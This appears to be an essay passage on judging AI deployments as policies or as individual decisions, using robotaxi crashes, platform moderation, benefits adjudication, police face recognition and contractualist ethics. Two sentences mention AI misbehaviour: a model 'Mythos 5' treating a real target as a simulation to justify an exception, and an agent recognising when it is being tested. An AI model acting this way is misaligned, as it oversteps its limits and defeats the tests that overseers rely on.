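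But Cruise's cars shared their software, and the cause was in that software. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed, as the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise changed the software and issued a recall. The DMV's inference therefore looks sound in hindsight, although the DMV made it before anyone had published the cause.

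As a further reason for the suspension, the DMV said that the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended at the first stop, and that nobody from the company mentioned the rest. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat different account. According to the findings that Cruise published, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. They meant to play the full video rather than describe the dragging, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead in those briefings. Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 over a written report. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a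 deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of giving the federal regulator a false record.

How a company handles one crash matters for the whole fleet because a regulator can't ride in every car and depends on the company's own evidence. If the company leaves out the worst 20 feet of a crash, officials have reason to doubt everything else it has sent them. The remedy could still have been broader, since the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) left in place the company's permit for testing with a safety driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

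Waymo, Cruise's main rival, now has enough driving behind it for the opposite approach. Through June 2026 its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
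| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. By a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This adjustment favors Waymo slightly, since the 82% would be about 74% without it.

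The 95% figure compares roughly three Waymo crashes with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Chance variation in those three means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths alone are harder to judge because human drivers, at one death per 74 million miles, would cause fewer than four in the distance Waymo has driven. The benchmark also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so beating it doesn't show that the taxis are better than a sober, attentive driver.

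Outside researchers have reached similar results with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. The researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and kept the 22% they judged an ordinary driver would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't disclose how far their cars drive without a human. So although officials can examine any company's individual crashes, outsiders can't judge most companies' fleets as a whole.

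A very good average can contain a bad pattern. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. Waymo's figures by type of victim don't show this pattern, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists. But in late 2025 Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, and Waymo recalled its software that December. No one had been injured, so the crash rates didn't reflect the problem.

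Lawyers disagree about whether a lawsuit over a self-driving car crash should judge the whole fleet or the individual car's driving. The argument for judging the fleet is that a single operating system drives every car. A crash by a car in working order therefore results from the design, and the fleet's record is the best evidence about that design. Under one version of this approach, a manufacturer would meet its duty to design its cars reasonably if testing showed they were at least twice as safe as conventional cars and it warned buyers about the remaining risk. It would still be liable for broken hardware and programming errors.

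In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) want courts to judge the driving. They propose a legal category of "computer driver", held to the same standard of care as a person, with the manufacturer responsible for any negligence. Just as a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", a car's excellent record elsewhere would be no defence if it ran a red light and killed someone.

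The Cruise crash shows a problem with the fleet approach. Under it, the manufacturer pays if mistaking a frontal collision for a side impact was a programming error, but might not if it was a limit of a working design. The injured woman's claim shouldn't depend on which of these an engineer decides it was. Widen and Koopman's rule avoids the question, since a human driver would struggle to justify driving on with a pedestrian under the car. A fleet that injures far fewer people should also face far fewer claims, which weakens the objection from supporters of the fleet approach that case-by-case liability will slow down a technology that saves lives. The fleet's record is still the right evidence for deciding whether to allow the cars on the road at all. Waymo writes a safety case arguing that its cars are safe enough before it releases each version, and uses the crash record afterwards to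 check that process, not as proof of safety.

### Content moderation

Large platforms remove millions of posts, too many to study one by one as investigators can with serious crashes. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that looking at removals individually gives a false picture of what platforms do. People usually think of a platform as something like a court, with written rules, moderators who apply them to posts, and appeals for users who disagree. Regulators who accept this view tend to demand more appeals.

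Douek objects that the most influential decisions come earlier and concern no particular post. A platform decides how its feed ranks posts, what its automatic filters look for, and how many moderators to hire for each language. Appeals rarely reach these decisions. They also come mostly from people whose posts the platform took down, so they reveal little about abuse it wrongly left up, or about users who stopped posting because of that abuse. She would have regulators look at the system instead. For example, platforms would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying, publish yearly plans and reports on how they moderate, and group complaints to look for patterns.

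One objection is that a yearly report doesn't help a shopkeeper who has lost the account she sells through. Another, which Douek recognises, is that platforms hold the data and could produce impressive paperwork while changing very little. Systemic rules might also give governments a less visible way to suppress lawful speech. An author can challenge an official order to delete a post, but if officials press a platform to "reduce risk" and it ranks a whole subject lower, the affected authors may never find out.

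A single post can also expose a fault in the system. In October 2020 Instagram's automatic filter removed a Brazilian user's pictures about the symptoms of breast cancer because they showed nipples, which the rules allowed for that purpose. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook (now Meta) had set up to review its decisions. Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, but restoring it had not fixed the filter. The Board ruled anyway and recommended that the company get better at detecting text in images, since the pictures included the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. The company then improved its filter.

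The Board can't do this often. In 2021 it received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases. Choosing cases that point to a wider fault makes good use of its few decisions, but it also means that the share of cases in which the Board overturns Meta's decision doesn't measure Meta's error rate.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires review of both individual moderation decisions and platforms' systems as a whole. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and allow at least six months for a complaint. Software alone may not decide the complaint. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decision isn't binding. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the systemic risks from their design and moderation, including risks to elections, children and fundamental rights. They have to reduce those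 risks and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission reported that dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Only people with a strong grievance go that far, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary removals are wrong. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, which gives regulators some way to connect individual decisions to a platform's moderation as a whole. But the appeal rules don't oblige a platform that loses one dispute to look for the same mistake in other people's posts.

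In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The fine concerned the design of the blue check mark, which the Commission considered deceptive, along with X's advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. None of these issues involved whether X had been right to remove or keep a particular post, so an appeals desk would probably not have addressed them.

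### Benefits decisions

American courts judge the procedures of a benefits programme by how they work for most people. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

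The Court weighed what a claimant stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (and how far another safeguard would reduce it), and the cost to the government. Lawyers often write this as a rough inequality, though the Court did not. A safeguard is worth having if

ΔP × L > C

where ΔP is the fall in the chance of a wrong decision, L is the loss a wrong decision causes, and C is the cost of the safeguard in each case. Suppose a hearing costs $1,000 and cuts wrong decisions from 5% to 3%. It is worth holding only if a wrong decision costs the claimant more than $50,000. If the typical loss is a few months' delayed payments, the answer is no, even though a few claimants will lose their homes.

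Eldridge lost 6–2. The majority wrote that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Most disability decisions rested on medical reports, which the majority thought officials could assess well enough on paper. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's lender had foreclosed on the family's home and that creditors had repossessed their furniture, leaving the whole family to sleep in one bed.

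The Court also had trouble establishing how often officials made mistakes. The reversal rate was 58.6% among decisions that claimants took all the way to a hearing, but 3.3% overall. Each side preferred the figure that supported its case, and the majority gave neither much weight.

Under *Mathews*, averages determine what procedure everyone gets, but not whether a particular claimant is disabled. An official still has to decide that at the later hearing.

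Agencies often try to connect the two levels by checking a random sample of decisions. For almost 15 years, staff lawyers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions and sent back any with legal errors before the Board issued them. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues, treats the programme as an experiment, which the random selection made possible. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the reviewed decisions were no less likely to be appealed or reversed than the rest.

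They blame the way the Board used the results. The Board also calculated its official accuracy rate from the reviewers' findings, and usually reported it as above 90%. Each flagged error lowered that rate, so the reviewers had a reason to flag few. Meanwhile, the court above the Board was sending back most of the decisions that reached it. Appealed cases are harder than average, but the gap is large. A benefits agency that published an accuracy rate from its own reviews of an AI agent could easily create the same incentive.

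*A Government Success Story* (2015), by Gerald Ray and Jeffrey Lubbers, describes a more useful arrangement in the Social Security disability programme. When the programme's internal appeals body sent a case back, staff recorded the reason in a standard form. They looked for recurring errors, designed training around them, and let judges compare their returned cases with the average. Ray helped to run the programme, so the title's claim of success deserves less weight than the veterans' experiment. But the design makes sense, because the records of individual corrections also helped staff find other mistakes.

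Australia's Robodebt scheme had no such connection. From 2015 to 2019 the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the scheme divided a year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Disproving the result sometimes required payslips from years earlier, and people who couldn't disprove it received a debt.

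Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$300 a fortnight. Under the scheme, the government would calculate that it had overpaid her by A$350 in each of 13 fortnights, and would demand A$4,550. She owes nothing, but an official who checked the arithmetic on her letter would find no mistake in it.

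People reviewing single cases found the flaw early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in other cases. The government didn't appeal, which kept the issue out of a higher court, and tribunal decisions at that level were private. The government dropped those debts but kept sending letters to everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero. That November, the government conceded in a court order in Deanna Amato's case that her debt was unlawful.

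By then it had raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It repaid the money it had collected and settled a class action in 2020. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Australia already had some whole-policy review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. Carney, who had only a few files to review, had asked the better question, which was whether averaging was lawful. But Australia lacked any requirement that the department apply his answer to the other debts it had calculated in the same way.

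### Police face recognition

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police watchlist. South Wales Police used it about 50 times in 2017 and 2018 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near the cameras twice in Cardiff, challenged the force's use of it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds.

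Two of the successful grounds show that a court can fault an arrangement even if no officer has misused it. The force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The force also breached its equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased. The police couldn't easily have checked for bias from their own records, since they deleted the data of almost everyone the cameras scanned.

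Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. He argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The court considered the effect equally negligible for him and for each of the others, and refused to multiply it by their number. So the judges examined the rules for the system as a whole, but weighed its burden on each person separately.

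London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. It allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. In April 2026, two High Court judges upheld the policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. They found that it answered the questions of who and where on which South Wales Police had lost, and that senior officers had to authorise each deployment and assess whether it was proportionate.

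Shaun Thompson had good reason to sue after officers stopped him in February 2024. Cameras near London Bridge had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. This happened seven months before the policy under review came into force, so his claim couldn't settle whether officers had treated him properly under the old policy, and his experience was poor evidence of how the new one worked.

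The judges also refused to admit expert reports about how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked, because the legal question was whether the policy constrained officers clearly enough. That was reasonable for a court deciding a narrow point of law, but someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system would want that evidence. The Metropolitan Police's trial in Croydon, in south London, provides some of it. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras over six months and police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Neither number measures how many others the police stopped by mistake.

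Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses that the narrow framing of the London case left much unanswered. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. Bridges had won on the equality duty without proving any bias. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow. Even if the appeal fails, someone else could still bring the two claims that weren't argued, using records from the cameras the force plans to put up in the West End.

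## Does a justified policy justify each action under it?

The judges who upheld London's face recognition policy did not have to decide whether officers had treated Shaun Thompson properly. Moral philosophers have long argued about how far the verdict on a policy settles the verdict on an act under it, and vice versa. Some acts under a good policy might still be unjustified, and a series of acts that each seem fine might together make a bad policy.

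### The judge and the legislator

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action under it, using a conversation between a father and his son. The son asks why J was put in jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son had asked why people put other people in jail at all, the father would have answered that it protects good people from bad ones. He justifies jailing J by what J did, but would justify the practice of jailing people by its future effects.

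Rawls thinks this settles much of an old dispute about punishment. Retributivists hold that people should be punished because they deserve it, and utilitarians hold that punishment is right only if it makes society better off. In Rawls's view, the retributive reason applies to the judge, who must ask only whether the defendant broke the law, and the utilitarian reason applies to the legislator, who decides what laws and penalties to have.

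The philosopher E. F. Carritt objected that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if that would stop a wave of cruel crimes and everyone believed he was guilty. Rawls replies by asking who would have the authority to do it. Somebody would have to set up an institution, which he calls "telishment", that lets officials frame innocent people when they think it best for society. Nobody could then tell whether a convict had been punished or telished, and everybody would wonder if they were next. Rawls thinks such an institution would almost certainly do more harm than good. So a utilitarian can support the penal system without supporting the hanging, because the system gives no official the power to order it.

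This depends on a prediction about how telishment would work, and Rawls claims only that his approach makes utilitarians much less likely to justify too much. His point about authority is stronger. A baseball player can argue between seasons that batters should get four strikes, but a batter who asks for a fourth strike during a game because it would be best on the whole this time has misunderstood the game. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise may plead that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, but not just that breaking it was slightly better overall.

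Rawls contrasts rules like these with rules of thumb, which only summarise what has usually worked and which people may drop in unusual cases. The benefits agency has both kinds. "Study grants do not count as income" helps define the benefit. "Check any claim with round-number earnings" is a rule of thumb, and a caseworker who has already seen the payslips can ignore it.

### Why keep a rule when breaking it does better?

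If people adopt rules for their good consequences, it seems odd to follow one when breaking it would do more good. J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship", as Wiland notes in *The Incoherence Objection in Moral Theory* (2010). This is an objection to rule-consequentialism, the theory that the rules with the best consequences determine which acts are wrong. Critics argue that if its supporters add an exception whenever breaking a rule would do more good, they end up requiring the same acts they would require without rules. If they refuse to add these exceptions, they seem to work against their own aim.

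Brad Hooker, the theory's best-known current defender, answers both halves in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). He compares codes of rules by what happens when a society teaches and accepts them, rather than by what would happen if everyone complied perfectly. Suppose a simple code would produce n units of good once people accept it, and a complicated one n + 5. If teaching the simple code uses up 1 unit and teaching the complicated one uses up 7, the simple code does more good overall, n − 1 units compared with n − 2. If a ban on stealing has fifty exceptions, people are also tempted to decide that one of them applies, and everyone else is less sure of keeping their property.

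Hooker replies to the charge of incoherence that a rule-consequentialist needn't aim to maximise the good. She may only want to act in ways she can defend impartially, and think these rules best describe how to do so. He admits this defence is weaker for someone who came to the theory because she wanted the best consequences. He also includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. It applies only when the stakes are very large, and he concedes that this threshold is vague.

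Part of Hooker's case depends on facts about people and may not apply to an AI agent, which could easily store 10,000 exceptions. But claimants still need to know what to expect, and models, like people, can reason their way to a convenient exception, as Mythos 5 did when it treated a real target as a simulation.

### When harmless acts add up

The opposite inference is that a policy is acceptable if each act under it is acceptable. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against this with a story about a thousand torturers. At first, each torturer had one victim and turned a switch on a machine a thousand times. The victim couldn't notice the effect of any single turn, but was in severe pain by the end. Now each torturer instead presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably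 worse.

Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to. One explanation is that each adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which makes a large total. The other is that each knowingly joins a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit prefers to rely on the second explanation, because many people doubt that anyone can suffer more without being able to notice.

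Those doubts lead to an objection. If one torturer stays at home, no victim feels any difference. So if pain can't lessen without the sufferer noticing, he would have hurt nobody by taking part.

Parfit answers with a case about thirsty men and a cart of water. A man who drinks a tenth of a pint wouldn't notice an extra thousandth of a pint. If a difference he can't notice never matters, he is no better off with 101 thousandths than with 100, no better off with 102 than with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint would then relieve his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which is absurd. Someone can avoid this conclusion by denying that "at least as bad as" is transitive, but must then accept that many acts together can make a pain much worse even though no single act makes it worse.

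This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ignore tiny effects, but a less complete defence of the group explanation. Parfit's principle applies only if the victims suffer most when every member of the group acts, and the objector denies that they suffer more from 1,000 torturers than from 999. Parfit says the principle needs a complicated qualification but doesn't give it. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, connects the problem to Chernobyl and Bhopal, where many people suffered effects that were allegedly imperceptible but slightly harmful.

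Suppose the benefits agent asks a claimant for one more document forty times in a month. Each request is reasonable and takes her ten minutes, but after almost seven hours she gives up. This is like the Bad Old Days, and the agency should be held responsible for the total burden. If forty separate offices each send her one request, the case looks more like the reorganised torturers, except that no office knows about the others. Parfit's principle applies only to those who know that enough others are doing the same. So perhaps nobody has acted wrongly, but the arrangement is still bad.

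### Chances beforehand or harm afterwards

Rawls's judge never means to convict an innocent person, but anyone who sets up a court knows that it will sometimes convict one. Whether a policy is justified therefore depends partly on how to count foreseeable harm to people nobody has identified in advance.

The dispute is sharpest among contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is right if it fits principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so no number of mild headaches outweighs one death. (The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in the Bridges case, refusing to multiply a negligible intrusion by the number of faces scanned.) Contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against each policy and choose the policy for which that complaint is weakest. But a complaint could be about a person's prospects beforehand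 (*ex ante*) or about what actually happens to her (*ex post*).

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging a policy by the prospects it gives each person. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves all of them but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. After the fact, a child who dies has the strongest complaint, so the ex post contractualist has to choose Vaccine 1, even though Vaccine 2 gives every child better prospects.

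Frick breaks the decision into a million decisions about one child each. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, assigns full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Ann can then expect 8 from Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 from Vaccine 2. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. Scanlon first took the ex post view, but later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

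Judging a policy by people's prospects can also seem to justify horrible policies. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) describes Scanlon's worry about a rule that picks a few people at random for painful, dangerous medical experiments against their will. Everyone might have better prospects under that rule, because the research would help far more people than it hurt.

Frick therefore adds the test that a policy is justified only if each of its component acts is justifiable to everyone when somebody performs it. The lottery itself may pass, but the policy fails when doctors later have to force a particular woman into the laboratory, because by then her prospects are terrible. The vaccination policy passes because nobody does anything further to a child who is known to be doomed.

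Rüger's reply is a case with only one step. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, permanently disfiguring the people in them (which leaves each at 9.5 out of 10). If you can see Zeta in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now make the boxes opaque, so that any hostage could be in the weak one:

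Shoot at the strong boxes: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52

Shoot at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

Every hostage now has better prospects if you let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should make that right. The number of hostages also matters in a way contractualists wanted to avoid. With 19 people in strong boxes, the figures would be 9.525 and 9.5, which would reverse the answer even though nobody's injury would change.

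Frick's defenders can accept the result, and Rüger admits that the hostages would ask for it. This seems to me independent evidence in Frick's favour, but Frick also concedes that looking at each person's prospects isn't enough in every case. Suppose a mine's money can either rescue one trapped man or cut the risk of death for 1,000 others from 3% to 1%. The trapped man has the strongest individual claim, but if the money is spent on him, about 20 more of the others will die. Frick thinks that enough expected deaths should outweigh his claim, and has to appeal to the total loss of life to explain why.

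In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) proposes an intermediate position. Suppose releasing a toxic cloud would kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but it is already fixed who would die, so Steuwer gives that person a full complaint against the release. If a truly random wheel picked the victim instead, each of the 40 million Californians would have only a tiny complaint.

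### The same 20,000 refusals

Take again the benefits agency whose AI agent would wrongly refuse 20,000 claims a year (2%), where caseworkers wrongly refuse 30,000 (3%). The caseworkers' mistakes are random, but the agent's could fall on people in different ways:

- **Random errors:** every claimant has the same 2% chance.
- **Unknown victims:** the agent will refuse 4,000 of the 20,000 every time, because of something in their files. The agency knows this from tests, but the testers deleted the names.
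- **Known victims:** the agency has learned that the 4,000 are people with an apostrophe in their surname.

If the only alternative is to keep the caseworkers for everyone, the views divide like this:

| How to judge the policy | Random errors | Unknown victims | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Use the agent | Use the agent | Use the agent |
| Prospects, given what the agency knows (Frick) | Use the agent | Use the agent, if finding the victims would cost too much | Keep the caseworkers |
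| Prospects, with fixed fates counted in full (Steuwer) | Use the agent | Keep the caseworkers | Keep the caseworkers |
| Harm afterwards, with numbers breaking ties (Rüger) | Use the agent | Use the agent | Use the agent |

The ex post view reaches its verdict in the last row because both policies leave somebody wrongly refused, with the same loss, and the agent leaves fewer. This may be surprising, since the view is supposed to protect victims. Its verdict changes if the alternative is a slow double check that makes everyone wait six weeks and refuses nobody wrongly. If a wrong refusal is 40 times as bad as the wait, a 2% chance of one is only 0.8 times as bad, so Frick would still use the agent, but an ex post contractualist would make everybody wait. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the general dilemma: counting actual outcomes makes the risks of most public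 policies hard to justify, while counting only expected ones makes contractualism hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis.

In practice the agency could send the 4,000 known victims to caseworkers, who would wrongly refuse about 120 of them, and cut the total to 16,120. That is better on every view in the table. Knowing the names seems to matter largely because the agency can act on them, whereas nobody can in Rüger's story. The agency also decides claims continually, about one every 30 seconds, rather than all at once as in a single round of vaccination. By Frick's test, a policy that was justified at its launch stops being justified for Ms O'Brien once the agency knows about the apostrophe and still lets the agent refuse her.

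Whether or not the policy is justified, the people it wrongly refused should get their money. The regulations entitle them to it, and an official hearing an appeal is in the position of Rawls's judge. She can't uphold a wrongful refusal on the grounds that the agent spares 10,000 other people a year. Hooker would probably agree, since a rule that agencies correct known mistakes is easy to learn and gives claimants a reason to trust them. But someone who judged each act by its total effect might leave a very small error uncorrected if fixing it cost more than the award.

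Compensation for the resulting harm, such as a lost home, is harder to explain. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims of acceptable risks should receive it. If the agency did what was best for a woman's chances, it isn't clear what it should compensate her for. On the ex post view, her loss itself gives her a complaint, and compensating her makes the policy easier to justify. Suikkanen would count both the harm people suffer and the risk they face.

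Frick's supporters could answer that compensation is a kind of insurance. If 200 claimants a year lose their homes and each receives £10,000, the cost is £2 a claim, which most people would gladly pay in advance. This argument works for claimants, who share both the risk and the benefit, but it works less well for a grocer who sold one of them food on credit and was never paid.

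## How should an AI assessment divide the work between the two levels?

A benefits agency can be right to keep its AI agent and still owe money to a claimant the agent wrongly refused, so an assessment needs a verdict on the policy and a way to judge individual decisions. American judges have the most developed rules for choosing between the two levels. Some of those rules suit an agency checking its own AI system, but others depend on features of courts and legislatures that the agency doesn't share.

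### Testing the legal analogy

Judges are right to be wary of ruling on hypothetical uses. Anyone can imagine a claim that the agent would get disastrously wrong, and a reviewer who rejected policies on that basis would have to reject human caseworkers too. But the agency can test an imagined claim by giving it to the agent 200 times and counting the refusals, whereas the justices in *Washington State Grange* had to guess how voters would read a ballot the state hadn't printed. The count is less reliable if the agent recognises the test, but it is still much better evidence than a guess.

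A verdict should also apply as broadly as the reason for it, as Fallon found Supreme Court rulings generally do. Suppose a transcript shows the agent counting a student's grant as income. If the cause is one wrong line in the agent's instructions, the verdict covers student claims. If the agent guesses whenever a record is missing, the verdict covers every claim with a missing record. If the agency switched to a new model in March without testing it, everything the agent has decided since then is in doubt.

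An agency can also remove the bad part of an AI deployment and keep the rest, as in *Ayotte*, if it meets two conditions. First, it has to recognise the bad cases when they arrive. It can identify student claims from the application form, but not claims where the agent will misread a payslip. Second, it has to check that what remains still works. Handing 60,000 student claims a year to caseworkers, at half an hour each, adds 30,000 hours of work. If the same caseworkers check the agent's other refusals, they will probably start checking them faster and less carefully.

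Courts defer to laws partly because voters elected the people who wrote them. The regulations on who qualifies for a benefit deserve that deference, but the agent's prompt and the monitor's settings don't, because an official or a contractor chose them. There is no democratic reason to presume those choices are sound until a claimant proves otherwise, and the claimant usually can't see the prompt or the settings.

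Courts also depend mostly on the evidence the parties bring, but the agency has every claimant's file, including the files of those who never complained. It can take a random sample of them at any time.

An assessment should weight applications by how much harm a mistake would do, as well as count them. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* cites 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario that affected US$101 million of payments, or about $89,000 per error. A count alone would make these errors look minor beside 20,000 wrong refusals. *Moody* left the weights open, but an agency that knows how much its mistakes harm people can set them.

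### Five rules for one agent

Suppose the agency's million claims fall into four classes. As before, the agent would wrongly refuse 20,000 people a year and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 30,000. The last column is the agency's estimate of what one wrong refusal costs the claimant.

| Class | Claims | Wrongly refused by the agent | Wrongly refused by caseworkers | Loss from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
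| Renewals | 700,000 | 7,000 (1%) | 19,600 (2.8%) | £300 |
| Ordinary new claims | 200,000 | 4,000 (2%) | 7,000 (3.5%) | £500 |
| Student claims | 60,000 | 7,200 (12%) | 2,400 (4%) | £400 |
| Emergency housing claims | 40,000 | 1,800 (4.5%) | 1,000 (2.5%) | £10,000 |

Call a class bad if the agent wrongly refuses more people in it than caseworkers would. Student claims and emergency housing claims are bad.

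Under a literal reading of *Salerno*, a policy fails only if it has no acceptable use. By that rule the agent stays in use because it handles renewals much better than people do, and it would stay even if it did nothing else well. The rule suits defects that affect everyone, such as the lack of an appeal.

A rule against too many bad uses, like the one in *Broadrick*, needs a limit and a unit to count. Suppose the limit is a quarter. Two of the four classes are bad, so the agent fails if the agency counts classes. Those two classes contain 10% of the claims, so the agent passes if the agency counts claims. They contain 45% of the agent's wrong refusals, so the agent fails if the agency counts mistakes. Someone who picked the unit after seeing the table could get either verdict.

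Under a rule of good general fit, like the majority's in *B.P.J.*, the agent stays in use because its overall error rate is 2% and the caseworkers' is 3%. Students could still ask the agency to take their claims away from the agent under *Salerno*, but they can't under this rule, because they make up only 6% of claimants and the policy fits the rest well.

Expected harm is the number of wrong refusals in each class multiplied by the loss from each, added up:

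Agent: 7,000 × £300 + 4,000 × £500 + 7,200 × £400 + 1,800 × £10,000 ≈ £25.0 million

Caseworkers: 19,600 × £300 + 7,000 × £500 + 2,400 × £400 + 1,000 × £10,000 ≈ £20.3 million

The agent makes a third fewer mistakes than caseworkers but does more harm, because more of its mistakes concern housing. If the agent decides renewals and ordinary new claims, and caseworkers decide the rest, the harm falls to about £15.1 million, which is less than if either decided every case.

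If staff time is included, at half an hour a claim and £30 an hour, having caseworkers decide everything costs £15 million a year in wages and becomes worse overall than using the agent alone. The split needs only £1.5 million of caseworkers' time and is still the cheapest of the three options. The £10,000 estimate does not need to be precise, because giving housing claims to caseworkers is worthwhile as long as a wrong refusal costs more than £750.

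Suppose instead that an absolute ban stops the agent from refusing any emergency housing claim, and a caseworker decides every claim it would have refused. If there are 10,000 such claims, including the 1,800 mistakes, and caseworkers catch half the mistakes, the ban saves 900 people from a wrong refusal but does nothing for students. Caseworkers spend about 1,700 hours on the checks, and the 8,200 people whom the agent would have rightly refused wait longer for an answer.

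| Rule | The agent as a whole | Student claims | Emergency housing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceptable use | Stays | Agent decides, unless students win a separate challenge | Agent decides, unless claimants win a separate challenge |
| Too many bad uses | Depends on the unit | Agent decides if it stays | Agent decides if it stays |
| Good general fit | Stays | Agent decides | Agent decides |
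| Expected harm | Stays for the other two classes | Caseworkers decide | Caseworkers decide |
| Absolute ban | Stays | Agent decides | Caseworkers decide any refusal |

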